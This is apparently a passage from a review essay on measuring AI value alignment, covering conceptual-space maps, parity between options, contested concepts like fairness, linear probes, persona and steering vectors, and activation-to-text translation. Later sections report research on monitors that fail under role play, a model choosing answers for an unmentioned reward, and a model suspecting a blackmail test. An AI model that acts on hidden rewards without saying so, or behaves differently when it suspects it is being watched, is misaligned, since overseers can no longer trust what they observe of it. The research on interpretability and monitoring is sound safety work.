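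The larger distances on the map are much less reliable than the pairs. Verheyen and Peterson could keep one case for each principle in 32 ways, and most of the resulting sets of ratings were indistinguishable from shuffled ones. Almost all the structure came from the similarity of the two cases within each pair. The experiment is good evidence that people group moral cases by principle, but weak evidence that, for example, precaution lies between sustainability and cost-benefit. The relation claim depends more on evidence about how the principles are positioned relative to one another.

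Lokhorst's question about the number of principles also remains open. The two-dimensional map could not separate autonomy from fairness, and students often applied either principle to cases meant for the other. Verheyen and Peterson accept that this could be a reason to prefer four principles.

Their use of two paradigms for each principle has the further advantage of letting a principle apply to some degree. Suppose fairness has paradigms at 1 and 3 on a line and precaution has paradigms at 7 and 11. A case at 5.5 is closer to 7 than to either fairness paradigm, but closer to both fairness paradigms than to 11. Each principle is therefore favored in two of the four comparisons and applies to degree 0.5. This allows for borderline cases, but, as Verheyen and Peterson acknowledge, it does not show how to weigh the two principles against each other.

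### Measuring alignment on a map

Peterson has suggested using such maps to give autonomous systems moral principles without first specifying a utility function, which would assign every outcome a number. He and Gärdenfors later proposed measuring how closely an AI system's values match human values by comparing them in a conceptual space. They treat alignment as specific to a domain, since a system could do well on fairness and badly on privacy.

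Any measure of this kind needs a definition of a match. For example, four cases might lie on a line, with a boundary at 5 between fairness on the left and precaution on the right.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Cases under the right principle | Average error in position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 4 | 6 | 9 | | |
| System X | 1 | 5.2 | 6 | 9 | 75% | 0.3 |
| System Y | 4 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 100% | 3.0 |

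System X places the cases almost exactly as people do but applies the wrong principle to one of them. System Y applies the right principle every time but treats the clear cases as borderline and vice versa. Y is better aligned if only the choice of principle matters, but X may be the safer guide to new cases because its errors are small and occur near the boundary. A linear map cannot repair Y's arrangement because it cannot put the cases in the right order.

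### Options that are on a par

Regions can show which principle applies to a case, but people also want to know which option is better. The philosopher Ruth Chang's work on hard choices gives a reason to doubt that a single score, such as the projection of an activation on an "ethics" direction, is enough to determine this.

Suppose someone is choosing between a job at a law firm and one in an orchestra, and after careful thought judges neither to be better. The law firm then offers slightly more money. The new offer is better than the original one, but it need not be better than the orchestra job. This small-improvement argument implies that the two original jobs were not equally good. If they had been, anything better than one would also have been better than the other. Chang concludes that the jobs are on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good.

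No assignment of a single real number to each option can represent these judgments. Suppose the law firm has score s(L), the improved offer s(L⁺) and the orchestra s(O). Two real numbers are equal if neither is larger, so s(L) = s(O), because neither job is better. The raise is an improvement, so s(L⁺) > s(L). Then s(L⁺) > s(O), which contradicts the judgment that the improved offer is not better than the orchestra. The proof does not depend on the score being linear, so a nonlinear probe with one output has the same limitation.

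Some philosophers accept the judgments but reject Chang's conclusion. Some argue that one job may be better without the person knowing which, and that a small raise would not remove that ignorance. Chang replies that people hesitate even when they can hardly be mistaken, for instance about whether they prefer the taste of a particular coffee or a particular tea. John Broome argues instead that "better than" is vague, so in such cases it is neither true nor false that one option is better.

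Others think that the two jobs cannot be compared. Chang argues against this by imagining a terrible orchestra job, clearly worse than the law firm job, that improves in small steps. If no small step can turn two comparable jobs into incomparable ones, the good orchestra job must also be comparable with the law firm job. Critics point out that arguments from small steps are unreliable with vague terms. By similar reasoning, a heap of sand would still be a heap after all but one of its grains had been removed one at a time.

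People's choices can reveal the problem with a single score, whether the cause is parity, ignorance or vagueness. A common model converts the difference between two scores into a probability of choosing one option. If people choose the law firm over the orchestra half the time, the two get equal scores. If they choose the improved law firm offer over the original 95% of the time, its score must be higher by ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The model then predicts that 95% will also choose the improved offer over the orchestra. If only 52% do, no set of scores fits all three rates.

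Much of the work on aligning AI with human values uses data that could hide the problem. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers and found that most do not define values and rely on preferences instead, which risks reducing complex concepts to binary choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also disputes that preferences adequately represent human values. Someone who must pick one of two answers cannot report that the two are on a par. Comparisons in which one option is slightly improved would reveal this, but they are missing unless a researcher deliberately includes them.

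### Several scores instead of one

A natural reply is that people judge jobs on several dimensions, so the analyst should keep several scores. Suppose the only dimensions are pay and enjoyment, their weights sum to 1, and any weight on pay between 0.3 and 0.7 is reasonable.

| Job | Pay | Enjoyment | Total with weight 0.3 on pay | Total with weight 0.7 on pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm | 8 | 3 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
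| Law firm with a raise | 8.5 | 3 | 4.65 | 6.85 |
| Orchestra | 4 | 7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Film composer | 7 | 9 | 8.4 | 7.6 |

One job counts as better than another if its total is higher under every reasonable weight. Checking the two extreme weights is enough, because the difference between two totals changes linearly with the weight. The raise improves the law firm job, but with or without it, that job is neither better nor worse than the orchestra job, as in the small-improvement argument. Composing for films is better than all the others. Under a stricter rule, which requires the better job to be at least as good on both dimensions, composing would not rank above the law firm job, because the law firm pays more.

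This reply works, and a linear map can supply everything it needs, because pay and enjoyment are two coordinates and each total is a weighted sum of them. The reply changes only the rule for comparing options, which no longer requires one of any two unequal options to be better. But the rule gives the same result whether the jobs are on a par, cannot be compared or have a correct weighting that nobody knows. An analyst can therefore use it to represent the hesitation without knowing what the hesitation consists of, so the rule does not capture parity as Chang understands it.

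Giving each option an interval instead of a single number works less well. On the usual rule, one option is better than another if its whole interval lies above the other's. The law firm could have the interval from 4 to 5, its improved offer 5.5 to 6, and the orchestra 3 to 8, which overlaps both, so the orchestra is neither better nor worse than either. But if the orchestra also offered a small raise, its improved offer would need an interval entirely above 8 to be better than its original one. The improved offer would then be better than both law firm jobs, so a trivial raise would decide the choice.

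Other intervals do not help. If each raise is an improvement, each improved offer's interval lies entirely above that of the original job. The improved offer whose interval starts higher, or either one if they start at the same point, must then also lie entirely above the other original job. A raise to at least one of the jobs would therefore always settle the choice, whereas in a hard choice neither raise may settle it. Comparing the lower ends and the upper ends separately avoids this problem, but each option then has two scores, which makes the model two-dimensional.

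### Fairness and other contested concepts

So far the dimensions have been known and only their weights uncertain, but for many value concepts people disagree about which dimensions count. In 1956, the philosopher W. B. Gallie called such concepts essentially contested, because people keep arguing about their proper use, with good reasons on several sides and no agreed way to settle the matter. Justice and democracy are standard examples.

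A linear readout of fairness depends on which view of fairness the analyst adopts. For example, two workers are to divide a £900 bonus. The first did two-thirds of the work, and the second has twice the need. The first worker's fair share is £450 if fairness means equality, £600 if it means reward for effort, and £300 if it means meeting needs. On each view, fairness peaks at an ideal amount, much as "lukewarm" lies between cold and hot, so no direction along the scale of money represents it. An analyst could instead look for a direction in the model's activations that tracks closeness to the ideal, but would first have to choose which view defines that ideal.

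Averaging people's ratings conceals the choice between these views. If a third of people hold each view, and each person's rating of a division falls with the square of its distance from their ideal, the average rating is highest at £450, the equal split. The group looks egalitarian, although two-thirds of its members reject that split. A probe trained on the average ratings would learn equality and might predict new averages very well.

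Separate weights for each person can handle this disagreement only if the map includes equality, effort and need as dimensions. *Interpretation as Linear Transformation* (Amornbunchornvej, 2025) models what happens when a dimension is missing. Each person has their own vector space of values, and a linear transformation translates one person's concepts into another's space. Suppose Ann judges fairness by equality, effort and need, and Ben only by equality and effort. The transformation from Ann's space to Ben's drops the third coordinate, so a scheme that Ann considers fair purely because it meets needs goes from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0), and Ben sees it as having nothing to do with fairness.

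The same would happen if an analyst with Ben's concepts read a model that had Ann's. Amornbunchornvej defends the linear map as a first approximation because any smooth map is approximately linear over small enough distances. But the disagreements people care about most, such as those between egalitarians and defenders of desert, may not be small.

People who disagree about what a term means may still be able to place it on a common map. In *Conceptual Spaces for Conceptual Engineering?*, Bendifallah, Abbou and colleagues (2023) studied the words that French feminists use for their political identities, such as "materialist", "queer" and "intersectional". One activist admitted in an interview that she had long called herself a materialist without really knowing what the word covered. Another said that everyone claims to put class and race at the heart of their feminism, but nobody means the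 same thing by it. There was also an argument over whether an association could call itself intersectional if some of its members were not of African descent.

The researchers then asked 81 French feminists to categorise examples and used the answers to represent the terms as regions in a space. They consider the attempt broadly successful, which is some evidence that the approach can go beyond colours and shapes. However, their stated aim was a compromise that stays as close as possible, on average, to how people now use the words. Such a compromise can help activists who want to stop misunderstanding each other. As a target for a linear map, it has the same weakness as the average rating of the bonus, because an analyst could not tell from a close fit whose concept the model has.

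## Reading values from model activations

Once an analyst has settled on one view of fairness, they can look for a direction in a model's activations that tracks it. But a high score on that direction doesn't show what role fairness plays in the model. The model could recognise fairness without acting on it, just as a con artist can recognise an honest offer, and even admire honesty, without ever making such an offer.

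### Recognising, judging and choosing

Suppose a user asks a model whether a weak poem is ready to publish, and the model can give an honest reply or a flattering one. A researcher reading the model's activations might conclude that the model recognises honesty, that it represents the honest reply as better, or that honesty guides its choice.

| What the reading reports | What it means for the poem | Evidence it needs |
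|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The activations distinguish candid replies from flattering ones | A probe works on new texts and topics, and does much better than on control labels |
| Evaluation | The activations mark the candid reply as the better one | The score still favours the better option when the speaker, the wording and the expected answer change |
| Guidance | The model gives the candid reply because it is candid | The score predicts choices in new situations, and changing the activations changes those choices as expected |

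A model's evaluation of an answer is hard to isolate because, in ordinary examples, the better answer is usually also the one people approve of, the one developers train an assistant to give, and the one the model is about to give. A probe trained on such examples could be tracking any of these. To tell them apart, an analyst needs cases where they differ, such as a prompt that asks the model to defend the worse option. Even if a probe does isolate evaluation, a single score for goodness will misrepresent two options that are on a par.

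Steering provides better evidence than prediction that a value guides a model's choices, but a large enough intervention might change a choice that the value does not normally influence. The evidence is stronger if removing the value's direction from the activations also weakens the behaviour and leaves unrelated choices unchanged.

### Directions for personas

Many researchers look for directions that represent character traits, often called persona vectors. *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) describes several such methods. Xiachong Feng and colleagues extracted steering directions for the Big Five personality traits by contrasting activations, and Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the process of turning a written description of a trait into a vector. These methods can shift a model's personality, but their developers also report that directions for different traits overlap, that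 some traits are hard to steer or can be shifted only so far, and that adding several vectors together can produce an unintended persona.

Xu and colleagues suspected that the space of personas is curved. They gave three language models about 2,000 personas, such as a paediatrician who avoids conflict and values harmony, and asked each persona 40 questions. They recorded the activations at the end of each answer and subtracted the activations for the same question without a persona. They then averaged these differences across the questions to get one point for each persona.

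The researchers measured behaviour separately, using 150 questions about what a persona would do in various situations. The questions drew on six psychological theories, including Moral Foundations Theory and Schwartz's theory of values. They then took a persona, a second that behaved similarly and a third that behaved very differently, and checked whether the first was closer in activation space to the second than to the third. Random guessing would be right half the time.

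| Distance between personas | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Straight line after rescaling the space | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| Shortest path through neighbouring personas | 65.8% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
| Shortest path, with local rescaling | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

The paths through neighbouring personas did best, which supports the idea of a curved space. But the method in the second row of the table uses a linear map, which stretches the directions in which personas vary little, and then measures straight-line distance. A linear explanation can therefore account for more than a third of the total improvement. This rescaling makes no use of the behavioural data. When Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear map to people's choices about pictures, agreement rose by 13 percentage points, so a map fitted to the personas'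 behaviour might close more of the gap.

Even the path-based distance, which did best, got about a third of comparisons wrong on what should have been an easy test. Each comparison used a persona, a similar one from the 5% that behaved most like it, and a different one from the 20% that behaved least like it. Distances in the space are only a rough guide to how a persona will behave, whether the space is flat or curved.

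Curved paths also improved steering between two personas. Three raters gave dialogues from intermediate points on the curved path an average naturalness score of 3.82 out of 5, compared with 3.41 for those from the straight line. The researchers' own measures of coherence showed clear gains where the curved path was much longer than the straight one and almost none where the two were similar in length.

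All of these personas came from instructions in the prompt, so the activations reflect which character the model is playing. Subtracting the activations recorded without a persona removes anything the model has in common across characters. If a model had values of its own that stayed the same in every role, this method would discard them.

### Why steering sometimes fails

Steering with trait directions is often unreliable. Earlier work found that adding a vector often produces the intended behaviour on average but has no effect or the opposite effect on some questions. Braun (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2025) investigated why, using the language model Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each set, the steering vector was the average difference between activations for answers that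 show the behaviour and answers that do not.

The average can hide a lot of disagreement between the individual differences. Suppose two pairs of answers give the differences (2, 0.2) and (2, −0.2). Their average is (2, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.995 with it. The differences (2, 3) and (2, −3) have the same average, but each has a cosine of only 0.55 with it. Both sets therefore give the same steering vector, but it describes the individual cases well only in the first set. Braun found that steering was more reliable for behaviours with higher agreement of this kind, and when the two groups of activations overlapped less along the steering direction.

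The result is useful because an analyst can check both properties before steering a model. Braun argues that steering fails when a straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. That is plausible, but agreement could also be low because a set of questions groups several behaviours under one label, in which case a separate linear direction for each behaviour might work.

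Braun also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well. If several directions work for the same trait, the angle between one vector for "honest" and one for "kind" is weak evidence about how the two traits are related.

### A factuality direction that reversed

Most tests of a direction use short, separate prompts. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracks directions over longer conversations, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. The researchers wrote yes-or-no questions with clear answers, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and balanced them so that "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. They gave the model each question with each answer filled in and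 recorded its activations as it processed the answer. They then trained a logistic regression, a common linear probe, to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, holding back a tenth of the questions for testing. They found an "ethics" direction in the same way, using questions about ethics.

They summarised how well a direction separates the answers with a margin score. If φ is the probe's score, x⁺ the activation for the correct answer and x⁻ the activation for the incorrect one, each question contributes

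φ(x⁺) − φ(x⁻)

and the margin is the sum over all questions. If the correct answer scores 2 and the incorrect one −1, the question contributes 3. If a conversation changes the scores to −0.5 and 1.5, it contributes −2. Because the probe is linear, φ(x) = w·x + b, the contribution is equal to w·(x⁺ − x⁻). The constant b cancels out, and so does any vector that the conversation adds to both activations. A negative margin therefore means that the difference between correct and incorrect answers has, on the whole, reversed along the direction. Moving the probe's cutoff cannot repair this.

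Without any earlier conversation, the factuality direction cleanly separated correct from incorrect answers to the held-back questions. The separation weakened when the researchers told the model that it was opposite day and should answer every question with the opposite of the truth, and it reversed when they added two examples. The ethics direction reversed too, and both results also appeared in another model, Qwen3 14B.

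The simplest explanation is that the directions tracked which answer the model was supposed to give. Gemma's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8% on opposite day, so the expected answers had reversed as well. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a new factuality direction to questions asked both with and without the opposite-day prompt. A direction that tracked only the expected answer could not fit both. They did this only for factuality, so this explanation could still be right for the ethics direction.

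They tested the new direction on two conversations. In one, from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma had written neither, but the researchers inserted them as if it had. They then asked general questions as well as questions about the topic of the conversation. Gemma's own answers were correct at the following rates:

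| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not asked |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not asked | 0% |

The new direction, too, still separated correct from incorrect answers to general questions, but its margin for questions about the topic became negative in both conversations. (For consciousness, "correct" assumes that the model has no subjective experience, which is partly why the researchers added the less debatable example of chakras.) The effect appeared in every layer where a probe could reliably detect factuality. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, so increasing model size may not remove it.

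The same problem occurred with Contrast-Consistent Search, which is trained without labels for which answers are true. It looks for a direction that gives consistent results for opposite answers to the same question. In 70 of 100 attempts, it found a direction that classified at least 90% of the held-out general questions correctly. After a long conversation, many of these directions did worse than chance, even on general questions.

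### What the direction was tracking

One interpretation is that the new direction always tracked a different quantity, which agreed with factuality in all of the training examples. A good candidate is what the character the model is playing accepts as true. A character who plays along with opposite day says false things but still knows the facts, whereas a character who believes in chakras accepts the false claims. The table shows how each candidate would mark the factually correct answer.

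| Questions | Factually correct | Expected from the model | Accepted by the character |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts, no conversation | + | + | + |
| General facts, opposite day | + | − | + |
| General facts, after the chakras conversation | + | + | + |
| Chakras, after the chakras conversation | + | − | − |

The original direction reversed on opposite day, as it would if it tracked the model's expected answer. The new direction was trained to stay positive on opposite day, and it reversed only for questions about the topic of the conversation. This matches the last column.

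The other interpretation is that the direction did stand for factuality, and the conversation changed which claims the model represents as facts. Some researchers describe such changes as updates to a model's beliefs, but Lampinen and colleagues think role play is a better description. When they had the model play both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the margin switched back and forth with the speaker. Science fiction stories, which are openly fictional, had much less effect than the conversations. When they added an exchange in which the model criticised its own statements about chakras, the margin partly recovered. A lasting change in the model's knowledge would be unlikely to reverse so quickly.

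But a model playing a believer in chakras may still encode the truth about them somewhere else, or it may encode only the character's view. To help decide between these, researchers could fit a direction to many conversations, including questions on their topics, and then test it on a new kind of conversation. If it worked, the model must have encoded the truth all along, and the earlier direction was tracking something else. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might still encode the truth in a nonlinear form.

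The uncertainty matters for safety whichever interpretation is right. Suppose a developer uses an ethics direction to monitor a model and stops the model whenever an action scores as unethical. If the direction tracks what the model's current character approves of, the monitor will fail when the developer most needs it, which is when a conversation has led the model to play someone who approves of the harmful action.

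The researchers recorded activations after the answer was already in place, so these experiments do not show that the direction influences answers. In a separate experiment, they found a direction in activations from just before the answer and used it to steer the model. With no earlier conversation, steering made the model more likely to answer "yes" to the questions about chakras, but after the chakras conversation, steering with the same direction made "yes" less likely. For the questions about consciousness, steering had a similar effect before and after the conversation, so steering that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

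### Inferring values with the wrong concepts

An analyst can draw the wrong conclusion about a model's values, even from a direction that keeps its meaning, if they misunderstand how the model represents the situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument about inferring values from behaviour. If someone stands in a bicycle lane without knowing what it is, an observer who assumes they know might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

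In the main example, Alice wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. She can reach the bakery's courtyard only through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will infer that she prefers fast food.

The remedy is to infer her preference and her understanding together. Suppose the observer initially thinks that Alice is equally likely to prefer either place and equally likely to know or not know about the building. That gives four combinations, each with a probability of one quarter. Her trip to the restaurant rules out only the combination in which she prefers the bakery and knows the way. She prefers the bakery in one of the three remaining combinations, so the probability of that preference is one third. If she goes to the bakery on another day, when it is open to the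 street, the observer can conclude that she preferred it all along.

Rane and colleagues tested this with simulated walkers in three mazes. Each maze had a pink goal and a yellow goal, and some of the obstacles had gaps that a walker might not notice. One walker preferred pink but overlooked the gaps, so it reached the pink goal in only one maze and went to the yellow goal in the other two. A standard program for inferring goals, which assumed that the walker knew about the gaps, confidently inferred that it preferred yellow. A program that inferred preferences and understanding together correctly inferred that it preferred pink.

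The researchers then showed the same routes to 100 people. In the difficult case, 70% correctly inferred the preference for pink, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier cases. People's judgments correlated at 0.970 with the joint program's and at 0.757 with the standard program's, but each correlation is based on only four cases. The researchers had told participants that some walkers might overlook the notches and would always choose their favourite goal if they thought they could reach it. The experiment therefore shows that people can use this information, but not that they would think of it unprompted.

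Mistakes about an agent's understanding can be costly when the agent plans far ahead. The paper gives an upper limit on how much performance can differ between a learner that takes the agent's understanding into account and one that does not:

γ / (1 − γ)² × largest reward × largest error about where an action leads

Here γ is the weight of each future step relative to the step before. The first factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. This is a worst case, and actual losses may be much smaller.

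Someone who doesn't notice a gap in a wall is mistaken about the facts, but two people can know all the facts about a division of money and still mean different things by "fair". *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) gives an example closer to a difference in concepts. Young children often think that a tall, thin glass contains more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. A child and an adult may both want to share juice equally and still disagree about which division is equal. An observer who ignored the child's concept of quantity would conclude that the child is greedy or generous.

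Access to activations does not remove this problem. If a model divides a bonus by need, an analyst who derived the fairness direction from equal splits may wrongly conclude that fairness is not one of its values. To find out which view of fairness the model applies, the analyst would have to probe for need, effort and equality separately and see which predicts its recommendations. A close match between the geometry of the model's concepts and that of human concepts would help, but, as the 2024 paper notes, it would not guarantee that the model uses the concepts as people do.

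### Nonlinear probes and regions

A nonlinear probe could help if a model stores the truth in combination with the role it is playing. Let r be 1 if the character accepts the facts about a topic and −1 if it rejects them, and let c be 1 if the character accepts a particular answer and −1 if not. For a true answer, r and c are equal, so their product is 1, and for a false answer it is −1. A linear probe cannot compute this product, just as it could not recover the colour of a disc in the Othello network, but a small nonlinear probe can. The nonlinear probe would still need training examples from conversations in which r is −1, and it could fail in another unfamiliar situation for much the same reason as the linear one.

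Another option is to keep the map linear but account for differences between regions when fitting it. The Jacobian lens, a recent method from Anthropic, reads concepts from a model's middle layers using Jacobians, which are tables of how strongly a small change in each activation affects each later value. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by dividing the activations at each layer into clusters, fitting a separate Jacobian to each cluster and combining them with learned weights. The resulting single linear map for each layer detected the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. The weights mostly discarded clusters that gave poor readings. Ayonrinde and Lindsey present this as a preliminary result, but it suggests that some failures of linear maps come from the examples used to fit them rather than from linearity.

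A region-based reading would instead compare an activation with known examples and assign it to the closest category, as in Gärdenfors's account. Unlike a projection, it could also show that the activation is far from every category. This might have given a warning in the chakras conversation if the activations there lie well outside the ordinary range, but that hasn't been tested. The gains may also depend on the case. Xu and colleagues' curved distance helped find rare personas from a few examples, but a straight-line distance in a rescaled space was good enough for common ones.

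### Translating activations into text

The alternative furthest from a linear map is to describe an activation in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues did this for several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They trained two copies of the model under study, one to write a short description of an activation and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. According to Anthropic, nobody can check a description directly because nobody knows what the activation encodes, but a description that allows an accurate reconstruction must contain much of the relevant information.

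The reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in activations. To test whether the two copies were using a private code that only looks like English, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their parts and translated them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

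This method can provide evidence about what guides a model's choices. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt implied that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations mentioned it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single point in the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector instead. The reward apparently influenced its choice, although the researchers warn that its behaviour on this prompt is brittle. A similar edit to change the rhyme in a poem worked only about half the time.

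Descriptions can also show how a model understands its situation, which is the information that Alice's observer lacked. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined, and its written reasoning did not mention a test, but the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". An observer without these descriptions might credit the refusal to an aversion to blackmail, when the model may also have refused because it suspected a test.

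There is no direct way to verify such a description, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether signs of suspicion became more common when the model had more reason to suspect a test. The descriptions contained more such signs in test scenarios than in ordinary use, and fewer when the researchers made a scenario more realistic. Of 50 transcripts from internal programming work, only two showed signs of suspicion, and both were conversations about designing tests.

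Individual claims in the descriptions are much less reliable. Many statements about the text the model had read were false, and training did not improve this. For example, a description might correctly identify the subject as Korean historical records but name a source that the text never mentions. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several points in the text were right more often than those that did not. These checks cover only statements about the text, so statements about the model's values could be more or less accurate.

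Describing activations in text does not require human concepts to form a vector space, or any single direction to keep its meaning in every conversation. But a reader still has to interpret the words. For example, "the model considers this division unfair" does not specify which view of fairness is meant. Text also has no built-in scale, so comparing how much two models value honesty requires some other measurement.

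Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of the mechanisms inside models. It now gives priority to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading a model's written reasoning may reveal less of what it is doing. Another reason is that investigations of harmful behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team already uses translations of activations into text for monitoring, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
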